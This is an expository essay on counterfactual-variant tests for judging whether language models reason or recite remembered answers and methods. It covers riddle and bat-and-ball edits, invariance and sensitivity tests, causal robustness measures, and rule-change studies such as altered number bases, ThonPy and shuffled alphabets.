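# Counterfactual-variant tests for telling language model reasoning apart from recitation

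## What the tests try to tell apart

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, may get a right answer by working it out or by recalling it. A counterfactual-variant test is a way to find out which. The tester takes a problem the model has probably seen before, changes something in it, and checks whether the answer changes when it should and stays the same when it should. Researchers have built these tests from school arithmetic, riddles, logic puzzles and games.

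An old riddle illustrates the difficulty. A cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that Sunday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models this riddle and an altered copy in which the cowboy rides out on Monday. The copy contains no trick, because a man who arrives on Sunday and stays one night leaves on Monday.

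Solving the original riddle is weak evidence of how a model did so, because the riddle circulates widely on the internet with its solution and often an explanation. A model could give the horse as the answer, along with a persuasive account of how one thinks of it, without having worked through anything. On the altered copy, a model that is repeating the old solution will bring up the horse again, while a model that is using the stated conditions will point out that Monday comes after Sunday.

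Across 30 such pairs, the models answered 84.9% of the originals correctly but only 50.7% of the altered copies, even though the graders accepted unintended answers that made logical sense. In 90.8% of the errors on the copies, the models answered as if the question contained a trick when it didn't. A hundred adults showed the opposite pattern, answering 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the copies correctly. The originals alone would have suggested that the models reasoned much better than the adults. The nine models were recent and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but all answered with their extended "thinking" mode off, so the figures don't show the best these systems can do.

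### Recitation and reasoning

*Recitation* here means giving a remembered answer or using a remembered method without checking that it fits the question. The model that brings up the horse in the Monday version is reciting an answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) calls this failure "phantom recall". The models it tested, released between October 2024 and May 2025, solved classic logic puzzles almost perfectly but confidently repeated the stock solutions when given altered puzzles that those solutions no longer fitted.

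A recited method is harder to detect, since the model need not have seen the particular question before. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ask the reader to imagine one model that has seen three school-level math word problems and another that has seen ten thousand. The first model may still have to work something out to solve its fourth problem, while the second may solve its 10,001st with only something like muscle memory, running a familiar routine even though the numbers and the answer are new.

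Following a learned routine can be a legitimate way to answer a question, as when a person does long division the way she learned it at school. The problem arises when a model applies a routine that does not fit the question, which is why the definition is based on the model's failure to check whether the routine fits.

Here, *reasoning* means deriving the answer from the conditions stated in the question. This definition concerns how the answer depends on the input and implies nothing about consciousness. Nwadike and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, and both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far. The Monday riddle hardly requires reasoning by their definition, but it does by the looser one, because a model must use the word "Monday" to get it right.

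Nwadike and colleagues also conclude that evaluators should examine a model's written working, because final answers alone show too little about the process behind them. Variant tests instead infer the process from the pattern of final answers to several versions of one question. This method doesn't depend on whether the written working is a true record of the computation, but the inference is uncertain because more than one process can sometimes produce the same pattern.

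A *variant* is an edited version of a source problem for which the tester knows the correct answer, or at least how it must relate to the original answer. The edit may change names, numbers or premises, or it may replace the rules of a whole task, as in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), where models did substantially worse under unfamiliar rules. Variants are used in two kinds of test. An *invariance test* checks that the answer stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. For example, if the cowboy becomes a sheriff, the solution is still the horse. A *sensitivity test* checks that the answer changes correctly when something relevant has changed, such as Sunday becoming Monday.

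Neither test is very informative alone. A model that answered "the horse" to everything would pass every invariance test based on this riddle, and a model that changed its answer whenever the wording changed would look sensitive. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses both tests. It reports that models sometimes answered mathematics questions correctly even when given none of the written working. They might have been working out the answers without writing the steps, or remembering them. The paper therefore tests models on small edits that change a question's meaning and, separately, on paraphrases that preserve it. A model that relies on memory should tend to keep its old answer when the meaning changes and may get the paraphrase wrong, while a model that reasons should change its answer only when the meaning changes.

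*Contamination* is the presence of test problems, or close copies, in a model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish it from a milder condition in which the training data contain examples of the same task but not the test items themselves. Contamination allows a model to recite an answer, and training on many similar problems allows it to recite a method, but neither proves that it did so. Similarly, a student who has seen the exam paper in advance can still solve it honestly, but the examiner can't tell from her mark whether she did.

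### Why familiar problems are a special case

A language model is a network containing a very large number of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Later stages of training use examples of good answers, human judgements about which of two answers is better and, especially for mathematics and programming, automatic checks on whether the result is correct. The first stage rewards a correct prediction regardless of how the network produced it. If the cowboy riddle appears many times in the text, each time followed by the answer about the horse, storing the riddle and answer together is an easy way to predict the text. The network can't store the answer to a sum that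 nobody has ever written down, so it predicts better if its numbers encode something like a procedure for adding. On familiar problems, a stored answer and a derived one are identical.

Asking the model to explain its answer does not solve this problem, because the explanations are in the training text too. Fascendini and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to distinguish a model that reasons from one that has memorized what reasoning looks like.

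Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models in the riddle experiment failed to evaluate whether the particular question called for a trick. They accept that expecting a trick could be described as a sensible guess, if nearly every question shaped like a riddle has one, but reply that the models still failed to make that evaluation. For present purposes, the reply seems right. Guessing from what questions of a certain shape usually require works well enough on usual questions, but it fails on unusual ones, where the user is likely to need the most help.

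### The question after the proofs of 2026

For some years the dispute was over whether language models reason at all. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how, around 2024, writers routinely put "reasoning" in scare quotes and researchers at Apple called the models' apparent thinking an illusion. Sceptics still had an easy target in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. The model had instead done useful retrieval work by finding overlooked papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that these papers already contained the solutions.

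Seven months later Bloom was one of nine mathematicians explaining a much more significant result. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The problem, which dates from 1946, is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid yields about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs, for some constant $c$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many $n$, $n$ points can be placed with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances among them.

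The model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture cannot have been recited, because no text contained it. The existing literature favoured the opposite conclusion, since Erdős and most experts believed the conjecture was true. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers writes that he had thought a little about the problem but had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. He also notes that the model had no human help after it was given the problem.

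It is fairer to ask whether the model recited its *methods*. Gowers observes that many of the ideas were already in the literature, and he suspects that an expert would have needed only a fairly short list of hints to find the proof. Erdős's grid corresponds to one number system, the Gaussian integers. The new step was to replace the Gaussian integers with an infinite sequence of ever larger systems, using tools that number theorists already had. This is evidence about how original the proof is, but much weaker evidence that the model was reciting in the sense defined above. Anyone who applies a known tool to a problem on which it has never worked must still show that it fits for the proof to hold.

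The second case is a bigger result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof together with the company's model, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later. Because a mathematician took part, the result is weaker evidence than the unit distance disproof about what a model can do by itself, although Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) counts it as the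 latest of hundreds of long-open problems that AI has solved since September.

So language models can reason, and a test designed to show that they never do would be a waste of effort. The open questions are when they reason, how reliably, and in which domains. The proofs are of limited help in answering these questions because a proof search can fail many times and only has to succeed once, with a checker rejecting the failures. Someone who asks a model a question usually gets one answer and has no checker.

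*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which appeared four days after the Riemann proof, measures reliability. The researchers gave 18 models elementary questions in families of four close variants. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When a model had to be right across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. These scores don't measure reliability in everyday use, because the researchers kept a seed question only if at least one model on their panel had already got it wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But they do show that a leading model in late 2026 can solve an easy question and then miss it on another attempt, or miss a close variant.

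### Advice without an answer key

In its announcement, OpenAI calls mathematics a particularly clear testbed for reasoning because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs. It also suggests that the same abilities will be useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. That may well be true, but in all of those fields an experiment can eventually expose a bad argument.

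A government whose companies hold a six-month lead in advanced AI might ask a model whether to offer its main rival a joint slowdown. Nobody knows the correct answer. No state has been through the transition to AI systems that outperform people at most work, so there is no record of how often each policy succeeds in similar cases. The outcome would not reveal the correct answer either, because the government will never observe the course it did not take, and a sound decision can turn out badly through bad luck.

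The lack of an answer key affects training as well as testing. When a program can check an answer, developers can reward a model for being right. For strategic advice, they must rely largely on people to judge which answer is better, and a judge who does not know the right answer tends to reward the one that sounds most like good advice. Skill in mathematics might carry over to strategic advice, but the proofs of 2026 are not evidence that it does.

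The training data do contain plenty of fluent writing on neighbouring subjects, such as the nuclear arms race, deterrence, trade wars and corporate rivalry, as well as a large and growing literature of opinion about AI itself. A model can draw on this to write a balanced, well-informed memorandum on the slowdown, with apt historical parallels, whether or not it has taken the scenario's particular facts into account. If the scenario states that neither side can detect cheating, and the memorandum recommends an arms-control treaty with inspections, the model has made the same mistake as with the cowboy's horse. The mistake is much harder to spot here because the scenario has no single word like "Monday" for the reader to check the answer against.

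Variants can help because an expert who cannot say whether the slowdown is wise may still be able to say how the advice should change when one fact changes. For example, if cheating becomes easier to detect and all else stays equal, the case for an agreement should not get weaker. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation, and it lets a tester find fault with a set of answers without knowing which of them is correct.

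## Choosing what to change and predicting the answers

Before running a variant test, the tester should write down how a reciting model and a reasoning model would each answer every version of the problem. If both would give the same answer to a version, the tester can't use it to tell them apart, however many models get it wrong. Fascendini and colleagues made such predictions for their riddles, expecting models to drop on the altered copies and people to show the opposite pattern. Predictions made after seeing the results are much weaker evidence, because a tester can find a way to explain almost any pattern of errors by memory.

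Developmental psychologists have long chosen their questions this way. In the balance-scale task, a child sees blocks on both arms of a scale and predicts which side will go down. The correct method combines the number of blocks with their distance from the middle, but a young child may only count the blocks. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* explains that Robert Siegler sorted the items into types. In one type, the side with more blocks also has them further out, so counting alone gives the same answer as the correct method. In another, the numbers are equal and only the distances differ, so a child who only counts will wrongly predict that the scale balances.

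### The bat-and-ball puzzle

A bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs \$1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost \$1.10 and the pair \$1.20. If the ball costs $x$ cents, the bat costs $x + 100$, so $2x + 100 = 110$ and $x = 5$. For any total $T$ and difference $D$, the method is

$$x = \frac{T - D}{2}.$$

The puzzle is famous enough that a model could have stored the answer, the formula or both. Three edits help show which it is using.

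A *surface edit* turns the bat and ball into a notebook and a pen, and the answer is still 5 cents. A *parameter edit* raises the total to \$1.30, and the same formula now gives 15 cents. A *premise edit* makes the bat cost exactly \$1.00, instead of \$1.00 more than the ball, and leaves the total at \$1.10. The formula no longer applies, and the ball costs 10 cents. A *rule change*, such as doing all arithmetic in base 9, changes the conventions of a whole task and suits a set of problems better than a single puzzle. Larger tests use the same kinds of edits. GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in school word problems, and MATH-Perturb changes competition problems so that their usual solutions fail.

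The predicted replies, in cents, are:

| Version | Recited answer | Recited method | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Surface edit: notebook and pen | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Parameter edit: total of \$1.30 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Premise edit: bat costs exactly \$1.00 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The surface edit doesn't separate a recited answer, a recited method and reasoning from one another. It is still worth running, because a model that fails it has trouble with wording, which would make its other failures hard to interpret. The parameter edit separates a recited answer from the other two. Only the premise edit separates a recited method from reasoning, but it can't show whether a reciting model has stored the answer or the formula, since both give 5.

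A tester who ran only the premise edit could also credit a model with reasoning it didn't do. A model that always subtracts the smaller price from the larger, as many people do, would reply 10, 10, 30 and 10. It would get the premise edit right by luck, but its other three replies would reveal the mistake.

Over the years, experiments with this puzzle have used edits from further down the table. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) suspected that models had seen the original and two other classic trick questions, so in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* they used 50 new versions of each. One bat-and-ball version, in which a potato and a camera together cost \$1.40, combines a surface edit with a parameter edit. GPT-4 answered 96% of the 150 questions correctly, which rules out a single stored answer for each puzzle but not a stored method. The same experiments showed how readily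 a model can pick up a method. An older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, got none of the bat-and-ball questions right without examples and about 78% right after seeing 30 solved ones. Its score would have been the same whether it had learned to reason about prices or merely to subtract and halve.

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, also tested premise edits. One of the classic questions is when something that doubles every day, such as the number of people infected with a virus, reached half its final size. In the edited version, the number grows by a constant amount each day. Five models averaged 86.8% on the originals and 12.5% on the edited versions, and about half of the errors repeated the original solution exactly. OpenAI's o1-preview, a newer model trained to reason at length, did well when only the numbers changed but averaged 10.0% on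 premise edits of all three puzzles, which is close to the "recited method" column. All these models are long out of date, so little can be inferred about current systems from these scores.

Some of Ma and colleagues' number edits are harder to classify. In one, a virus triples each day and takes six days to infect a whole city, and the model has to say when it had infected 1/27 of the population. They count this as a change of numbers only, since the underlying mathematics is the same. But a model might have learned the shortcut that Hagendorff and colleagues describe for the doubling questions, which is to subtract one unit from the total time. The shortcut gives five days, but the correct answer is three. For a model using the shortcut, this is a premise edit, and average accuracy did fall, to 68.5%. Whether an edit preserves "the method" depends on which method the tester suspects the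 model of using, so the written prediction should name that method.

### Why both kinds of test are necessary

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) gives a mathematical counterpart to the model that answers "the horse" to every riddle. One classifier labels every input "positive" and is wrong half the time, but small changes to the inputs can't make it do worse. Another makes no errors on unchanged inputs, but a small change to any of them can make it err. The first classifier is therefore better if judged only by resistance to small changes, even though it ignores its input.

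Training a model to pass one kind of test can also make it worse at the other. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed this with programs that recognize handwritten digits. Let $f(x)$ be the program's label for an image $x$, and $O(x)$ the label that people give it. After a small change from $x$ to $x^*$, an initially correct program can go wrong in two ways:

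$$\text{too sensitive:}\quad f(x^*) \neq f(x) \ \text{ although } \ O(x^*) = O(x)$$

$$\text{too invariant:}\quad f(x^*) = f(x) \ \text{ although } \ O(x^*) \neq O(x)$$

Developers usually guard against oversensitivity by choosing a distance $\varepsilon$ and training the program to keep its label for every image within $\varepsilon$ of the original. But the distance between two images doesn't reliably show whether their meaning differs. A large smudge may leave a 3 a 3, while changing only 20 pixels can turn it into a 5. The program can therefore still mislabel the smudged 3 if $\varepsilon$ is small, and it learns to keep calling the 5 a 3 if $\varepsilon$ is large. One program came with a mathematical proof that it would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change up to a certain size. On 50 images that a researcher edited by hand within that limit, it agreed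 with human judges only 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it assumed that such small changes never alter the digit. Programs that weren't trained to keep their labels within a set distance did better on the edited images than any that were.

A program that tracked meaning perfectly would make neither error, so the trade-off is not inevitable. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always matches meaning is as hard as solving the original task. The same difficulty arises with text. Replacing the bat and ball with a notebook and pen changes more words than deleting "more than the ball", yet only the deletion changes the answer. Counting changed words therefore can't separate surface edits from premise edits, so someone who can solve the problem has to sort them.

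Language models can also fail to change their answers when they should. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave leading models of that year edited versions of 50 programming problems. When they deleted most of a problem's description, the models still wrote programs that passed the original tests in 85% of cases, often with the help of a descriptive function name left in the prompt. When they instead swapped a crucial word, such as "max" for "min", only 54% of the programs stopped passing the original tests. That figure probably overstates how often the models adapted, since it also counts programs that failed because of unrelated bugs.

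### Measuring the effect of an edit

*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes both kinds of test with one set of formulas. Suppose the question is how many trees Mark has if he starts with 12 and plants 13 more. The question consists of a text $T$ and numbers $N$. The text contains the operations $O$ (here, addition) and a surface form $S$ (Mark, trees, planting) that doesn't affect the arithmetic. Together $O$ and $N$ determine the correct result $G$, and the model gives a response $R$.

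Let $P$ be the model's probability distribution over responses before an edit and $P'$ the distribution after it. The simplest measure of change, $\delta(P, P')$, is 1 if the model's most probable answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of the irrelevant surface is then

$$\mathrm{DCE}(S \to R) = \mathbb{E}_{t' \sim P(T \mid O)}\big[\delta(P, P')\big],$$

the average change when the tester substitutes a new text $t'$ with the same operations and keeps the numbers. DCE stands for "direct causal effect". For a model that reasons, it should be 0. The effect of the numbers is

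$$\mathrm{TCE}(N \text{ on } R) = \mathbb{E}_{n' \sim P(N)}\big[\delta(P, P')\big],$$

where TCE stands for "total causal effect" and the tester draws new numbers $n'$ while keeping the text. This should be close to 1, because new numbers nearly always change the result.

A high total effect could still come from a model that reacts to the digits themselves and not to the sum. Stolfo and colleagues therefore also draw new numbers that leave the result unchanged, such as 10 and 15 in place of 12 and 13:

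$$\mathrm{DCE}(N \to R) = \mathbb{E}_{n' \sim P(N \mid G)}\big[\delta(P, P')\big].$$

A model should not change its answer when the correct answer stays the same. The best GPT-3 model tested changed its answer in such cases 17% of the time on problems with two numbers and 87% of the time on problems with three.

On the bat-and-ball puzzle, a model that recites the answer has a surface effect of 0 and a number effect of 0. A model that recites the method has a surface effect of 0 and a number effect of 1, as does a model that reasons, so the tester must also change the operations to tell these two apart. Stolfo and colleagues could not change the operations without also changing the surface, so they compared the effect of switching to a text with any operations against the effect of switching to one with the same operations. A premise edit comes closer to the ideal because it changes the required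 operation and very little else.

The measure $\delta$ shows only whether an answer changed, so a change from 5 cents to 7 counts as much as a change from 5 to 15. Stolfo and colleagues add a second measure based on the probability the model assigns to the correct result, but many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. Without them, a tester has to check each new answer against an answer key.

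### Rules for a good variant

Researchers were making small, answer-changing edits before today's chatbots existed. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited items from ten standard language tests. One item shows two photographs with a sentence saying that two similar chow dogs are face to face in one of them. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats" makes the sentence false. A *contrast set* is a group of such similar items near the decision boundary, which separates inputs with different correct answers. Crude shortcuts are most likely to fail there. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, a strong model of the time scored 79.9 on the original items and 54.2 on the edited ones, and it got every item right in only 39.0% of the sets.

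A good variant makes one small change, so the tester knows what caused any change in the answer. But the change should not be so small that it looks like a misprint. Given "the bat costs \$1.00", a model may answer as if the word "more" had been left out by mistake, which is why the premise edit above includes the word "exactly". Gardner and colleagues also advise writing the variants without looking at a model's answers, since the tester may otherwise choose variants that reflect the quirks of that one model.

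The tester must then solve the edited problem from scratch, preferably with a second person checking. While grading, Fascendini and colleagues found that some genuine riddles had sensible literal solutions and that a trick could still explain some altered copies, and only then decided to accept unintended answers. Stricter scoring led to the same overall finding.

Testers can avoid working out a new answer by editing a question and then undoing the edit. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question, answer an altered version, and then answer again after a further edit restores the original. The first and last answers should match. This is a useful check on consistency, but a model that answers "5 cents" all three times also passes.

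The edited version should also be about as hard as the original, or a drop in accuracy may show only that the problem got harder. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their sets, with nobody answering items they had written. Human scores barely moved on film reviews (94.3 to 93.9) but fell from 95.2 to 88.4 on one reading test. Ma and colleagues saw their largest drop, from 99.1% to 1.5%, when they replaced prices that add up with distances that share a stretch of road, but their human volunteers also found those problems harder. The volunteers found the constant-growth questions easier than the doubling ones, so the models' failure there is better evidence of recitation, even though the drop was smaller. When the edit replaces the rules of a whole task, difficulty is harder to match, and testers add a comprehension check to see whether the model has understood the new rule.

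Finally, the original should be famous and the variant unpublished. Keeping a variant out of the training data is no longer enough, because many models can now search the web during a test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes searches that find only the name of a test from those that lead to a page with both the question and its answer, which the model can copy. A tester should therefore keep new variants offline or turn web search off. Old variants should also be replaced. Hagendorff and colleagues put all of theirs online, so models may now be able to recite the answer to the potato and camera problem as easily as the answer to the bat and ball problem.

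## Changing the rules of a task

Unlike the edits to the bat-and-ball puzzle, a rule change produces a new version of every question in a task at once. In the 2023 paper *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks, from addition and programming to chess and drawing, to find out whether language models had learned general skills or only procedures that work under the usual conventions.

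They treat a task as a function $f_w$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $y$ under a "world" $w$, meaning the set of conventions in force. For addition, the input might be 25 + 36, and the world includes the number base. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8 and the second column counts nines instead of tens. Five plus six is eleven, which is one nine and two, so one writes 2 and carries 1. The second column then comes to 2 + 3 + 1 = 6:

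$$f_{\text{base 10}}(25+36)=61, \qquad f_{\text{base 9}}(25+36)=62.$$

The *default world*, $w^{\text{default}}$, is the set of conventions behind most examples of the task in written text. A *counterfactual world*, $w^{\text{cf}}$, departs from it in some stated way. It need not be strange or missing from the training data, only less usual. The model reads one piece of text that gives the question and another that describes the world, and its answer is the output to which it assigns the highest probability:

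$$h(f,w,x)=\arg\max_{y'} P_{\text{LM}}\big(y' \mid \text{prompt}_f(f,x),\ \text{prompt}_w(w)\big).$$

If the model has a general procedure for adding, it treats the base as an input, and $h$ should match $f_w$ about equally often in both worlds. If its procedure assumes base 10, it will do well only in the default world. A large gap in accuracy is therefore evidence that the model relies on procedures specific to the default world. This inference requires that the model understood the new rule and that the two versions of the task are equally hard, and most disputes about these tests concern one of these conditions.

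### Sums, programs, syllogisms and guitars

Wu and colleagues tested four models from early 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and Google's PaLM-2. They ran most tasks both with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step." GPT-4 was generally the strongest, and the scores below are for GPT-4 unless another model is named.

The addition test used 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. In bases other than 10, it included only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that ignored the instruction and added in base 10 would have scored zero in those bases. The last column gives the results of a simpler test of whether the model understood the base at all.

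| Base | Plain prompt (%) | Step by step (%) | Comprehension check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 |

The programming task used an invented language, ThonPy, which is the same as Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. For example, `"qrstu"[4]` gives "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. On programs that print different results in the two languages, GPT-4 predicted the output correctly 73.5% of the time in Python and 24.8% in ThonPy, even when thinking step by step. It did better at writing programs. On problems whose standard solution breaks under the new numbering, its first attempt worked 82.5% of the time in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy.

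In the logic task, GPT-4 had to say whether a conclusion follows from some premises, ignoring everything else it knew. For example, if all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants, then all corgis are plants. One of the researchers rewrote 81 problems with sensible premises so that the premises became false. With step-by-step prompting, accuracy fell from 98.8% on the original problems to 82.7% on the rewritten ones. The selection of problems made a drop more likely, because GPT-4 accepted every original premise and could have reached the right answer from its opinion of the conclusion alone. The drop is therefore a poor estimate of how often false premises cause errors in general, but it does show that GPT-4 relied to some extent on the plausibility of the conclusion.

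In the guitar task, GPT-4 had to say where to put the fingers for 120 chords. In standard tuning, it got 47.5% right with the plain prompt. In "drop-D" tuning, which lowers the lowest string from E to D, it got 22.5%, although a player who knows the standard fingering can in principle press that string two frets higher. With two strings retuned, it got 1.7%.

### Familiar rules and step-by-step prompting

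GPT-4 did worse in bases 9 and 11 than in bases 8 and 16, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because bases 8 and 16 appear more often in text. Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 did better in drop-D, a popular guitar tuning, than in any of the other altered tunings. In a task about locating objects in a room, swapping north and south usually lowered performance less than the other changes did, and this swap matches a convention in some graphics software. When prompted to think step by step, PaLM-2 even did better after the swap (95%) than before it (84%).

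So "default" and "counterfactual" are the ends of a scale, and a tester who uses only one changed rule doesn't know where on the scale it lies. A good score in base 16 might reflect a general procedure for adding or a second one specialized for base 16. Testing a rare rule as well as a common one is safer.

Step-by-step prompting usually helped, but it often raised the default score too, so it didn't reliably close the gap. In the room task, it raised GPT-4's score from 79% to 98% with the normal compass directions but lowered it from 34% to 24% when the researchers rotated the directions by 90 degrees. It also lowered GPT-4's score in base 8 by 22 points. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for such losses. The instruction may lead a model to treat an easy task as a hard one, or the model may have memorized the answers without being able to derive them, so it makes mistakes when it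 spells out a derivation. The second explanation would weaken the case for treating a high score in base 8 as a sign of general skill.

Worked examples helped much more. With 16 in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, which would be unlikely if it could only recite base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, although their title presents the two as alternatives. They base this on two findings: the models usually beat chance on the changed tasks, and those that did better on the ordinary version of a task tended to do better on the changed one.

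They also see evidence of memorisation in how accuracy falls as the sums get longer. Going from two digits to four lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, but from 56.5% to 8.9% in base 11. On their reading, length mattered so little in base 10 because the model had stored the answers. I think that is unlikely, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. A well-practised method that rarely gets any one digit wrong would produce the same slow decline.

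### Checking that the model understood the rule

A model may get a base-9 sum wrong because it can't add in base 9, or because the words "base 9" had no effect on its answer. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues added a *comprehension check*, a much simpler question whose answer also depends on the rule. For number bases, the question is which number comes after a given one. The number after 28 is 29 in base 10 but 30 in base 9, where 8 is the highest digit.

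The check used 200 numbers per base. Half ended in the highest digit, so the model had to carry, and half ended in 0, to detect a model that carried every time. Numbers ending in 0 have the same successor in base 9 as in base 10, so a model that ignored the change of base would still score 50%. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%, so their near-zero results on base-9 addition are almost no evidence of whether they could add in a base they understood. GPT-4 scored 90%, so misunderstanding the base can explain only a small part of its drop to 23.4% on base-9 addition.

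A comprehension check is itself a task, so a model can fail it for reasons other than misunderstanding the new rules. The check for ThonPy used very short programs, and Wu and colleagues say they saw no easy way to test whether a model understood the language without asking it to run some code. GPT-3.5 scored 97.1% on these programs in Python and 21.3% in ThonPy with the plain prompt, which at least shows that the new numbering was the obstacle.

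Passing the check doesn't prove that a later failure is recitation, either. In the chess task, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and the model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. GPT-4 passed the check, naming the new starting squares perfectly. With step-by-step prompting, it judged 87.8% of openings correctly in ordinary chess and 53.6% in the altered game, where guessing would give 50%. Every opening in the test was legal in exactly one of the two games, so if GPT-4 had kept applying the ordinary rules, it would have scored around 12% in the altered game. A score near 50% looks more like guessing, or a mixture of the two sets of rules.

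The drawing task gives more direct evidence of recitation. The model had to write code that draws an object upside down or rotated, along with a line that should move in the same way. In several cases GPT-4 placed the line correctly but still drew the house or the penguin upright, which is the default answer that recitation predicts. Testers should therefore count both the total errors and the errors that match the default answer. In base 9, for example, answering 61 to 25 + 36 suggests that the model added in base 10, while answering 60 could be any kind of slip.

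### Equal difficulty

Even a general procedure will fail more often on a harder task. Wu and colleagues tried to keep their versions equally hard, but concede that this isn't always possible and that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. For example, base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average.

The problem is clearest in their music task, where the model had to name a given note of a famous tune, such as the fifth note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star". With step-by-step prompting GPT-4 was right 64.3% of the time in C major and 44.9% in other keys. Suppose that it found each note in C major and then moved it to the new key, as musicians often do. The changed task then has two steps, and if the second succeeds 70% of the time, the expected score is

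$$0.643 \times 0.70 \approx 0.45,$$

which accounts for the whole gap. Wu and colleagues reply that needing the detour through C major may itself show that the model had tied the tune to its usual key. That is a fair point about how the tune is stored, but a model that transposes it correctly has still checked which key the question asked for, so it isn't reciting in the sense used here.

The original and changed versions of a task must require the same work from a general procedure. They shouldn't be matched on familiarity, because the test is meant to detect how much harder unfamiliarity makes the task. Comparing two changed versions avoids much of the problem of matching. Adding in base 8 and adding in base 9 require the same steps, and neither base is the default, yet with the plain prompt GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Its slightly lower comprehension score in base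 9 can't account for the 59-point difference. This comparison is stronger evidence of dependence on familiar cases than the gap between base 9 and base 10.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Another way to judge difficulty is to give both versions to people. Researchers did this in a dispute over letter-string analogies, puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying how people draw analogies. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

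In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average score of a group of undergraduates on most types of letter-string puzzles. Hodel and West objected in *Response* (2023) that the puzzles might resemble the training data. They shuffled the alphabet and widened some of the steps from one letter to two, and GPT-3 did poorly.

*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024) made the test more systematic. Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the puzzles to people and three GPT models. Across all the alphabets, people averaged about 75% and GPT-4 about 45%. People did roughly as well with the altered alphabets as with the normal one, while the models got worse. GPT-4 almost always passed the comprehension check, which asked for the letter before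 or after a given one in the new alphabet.

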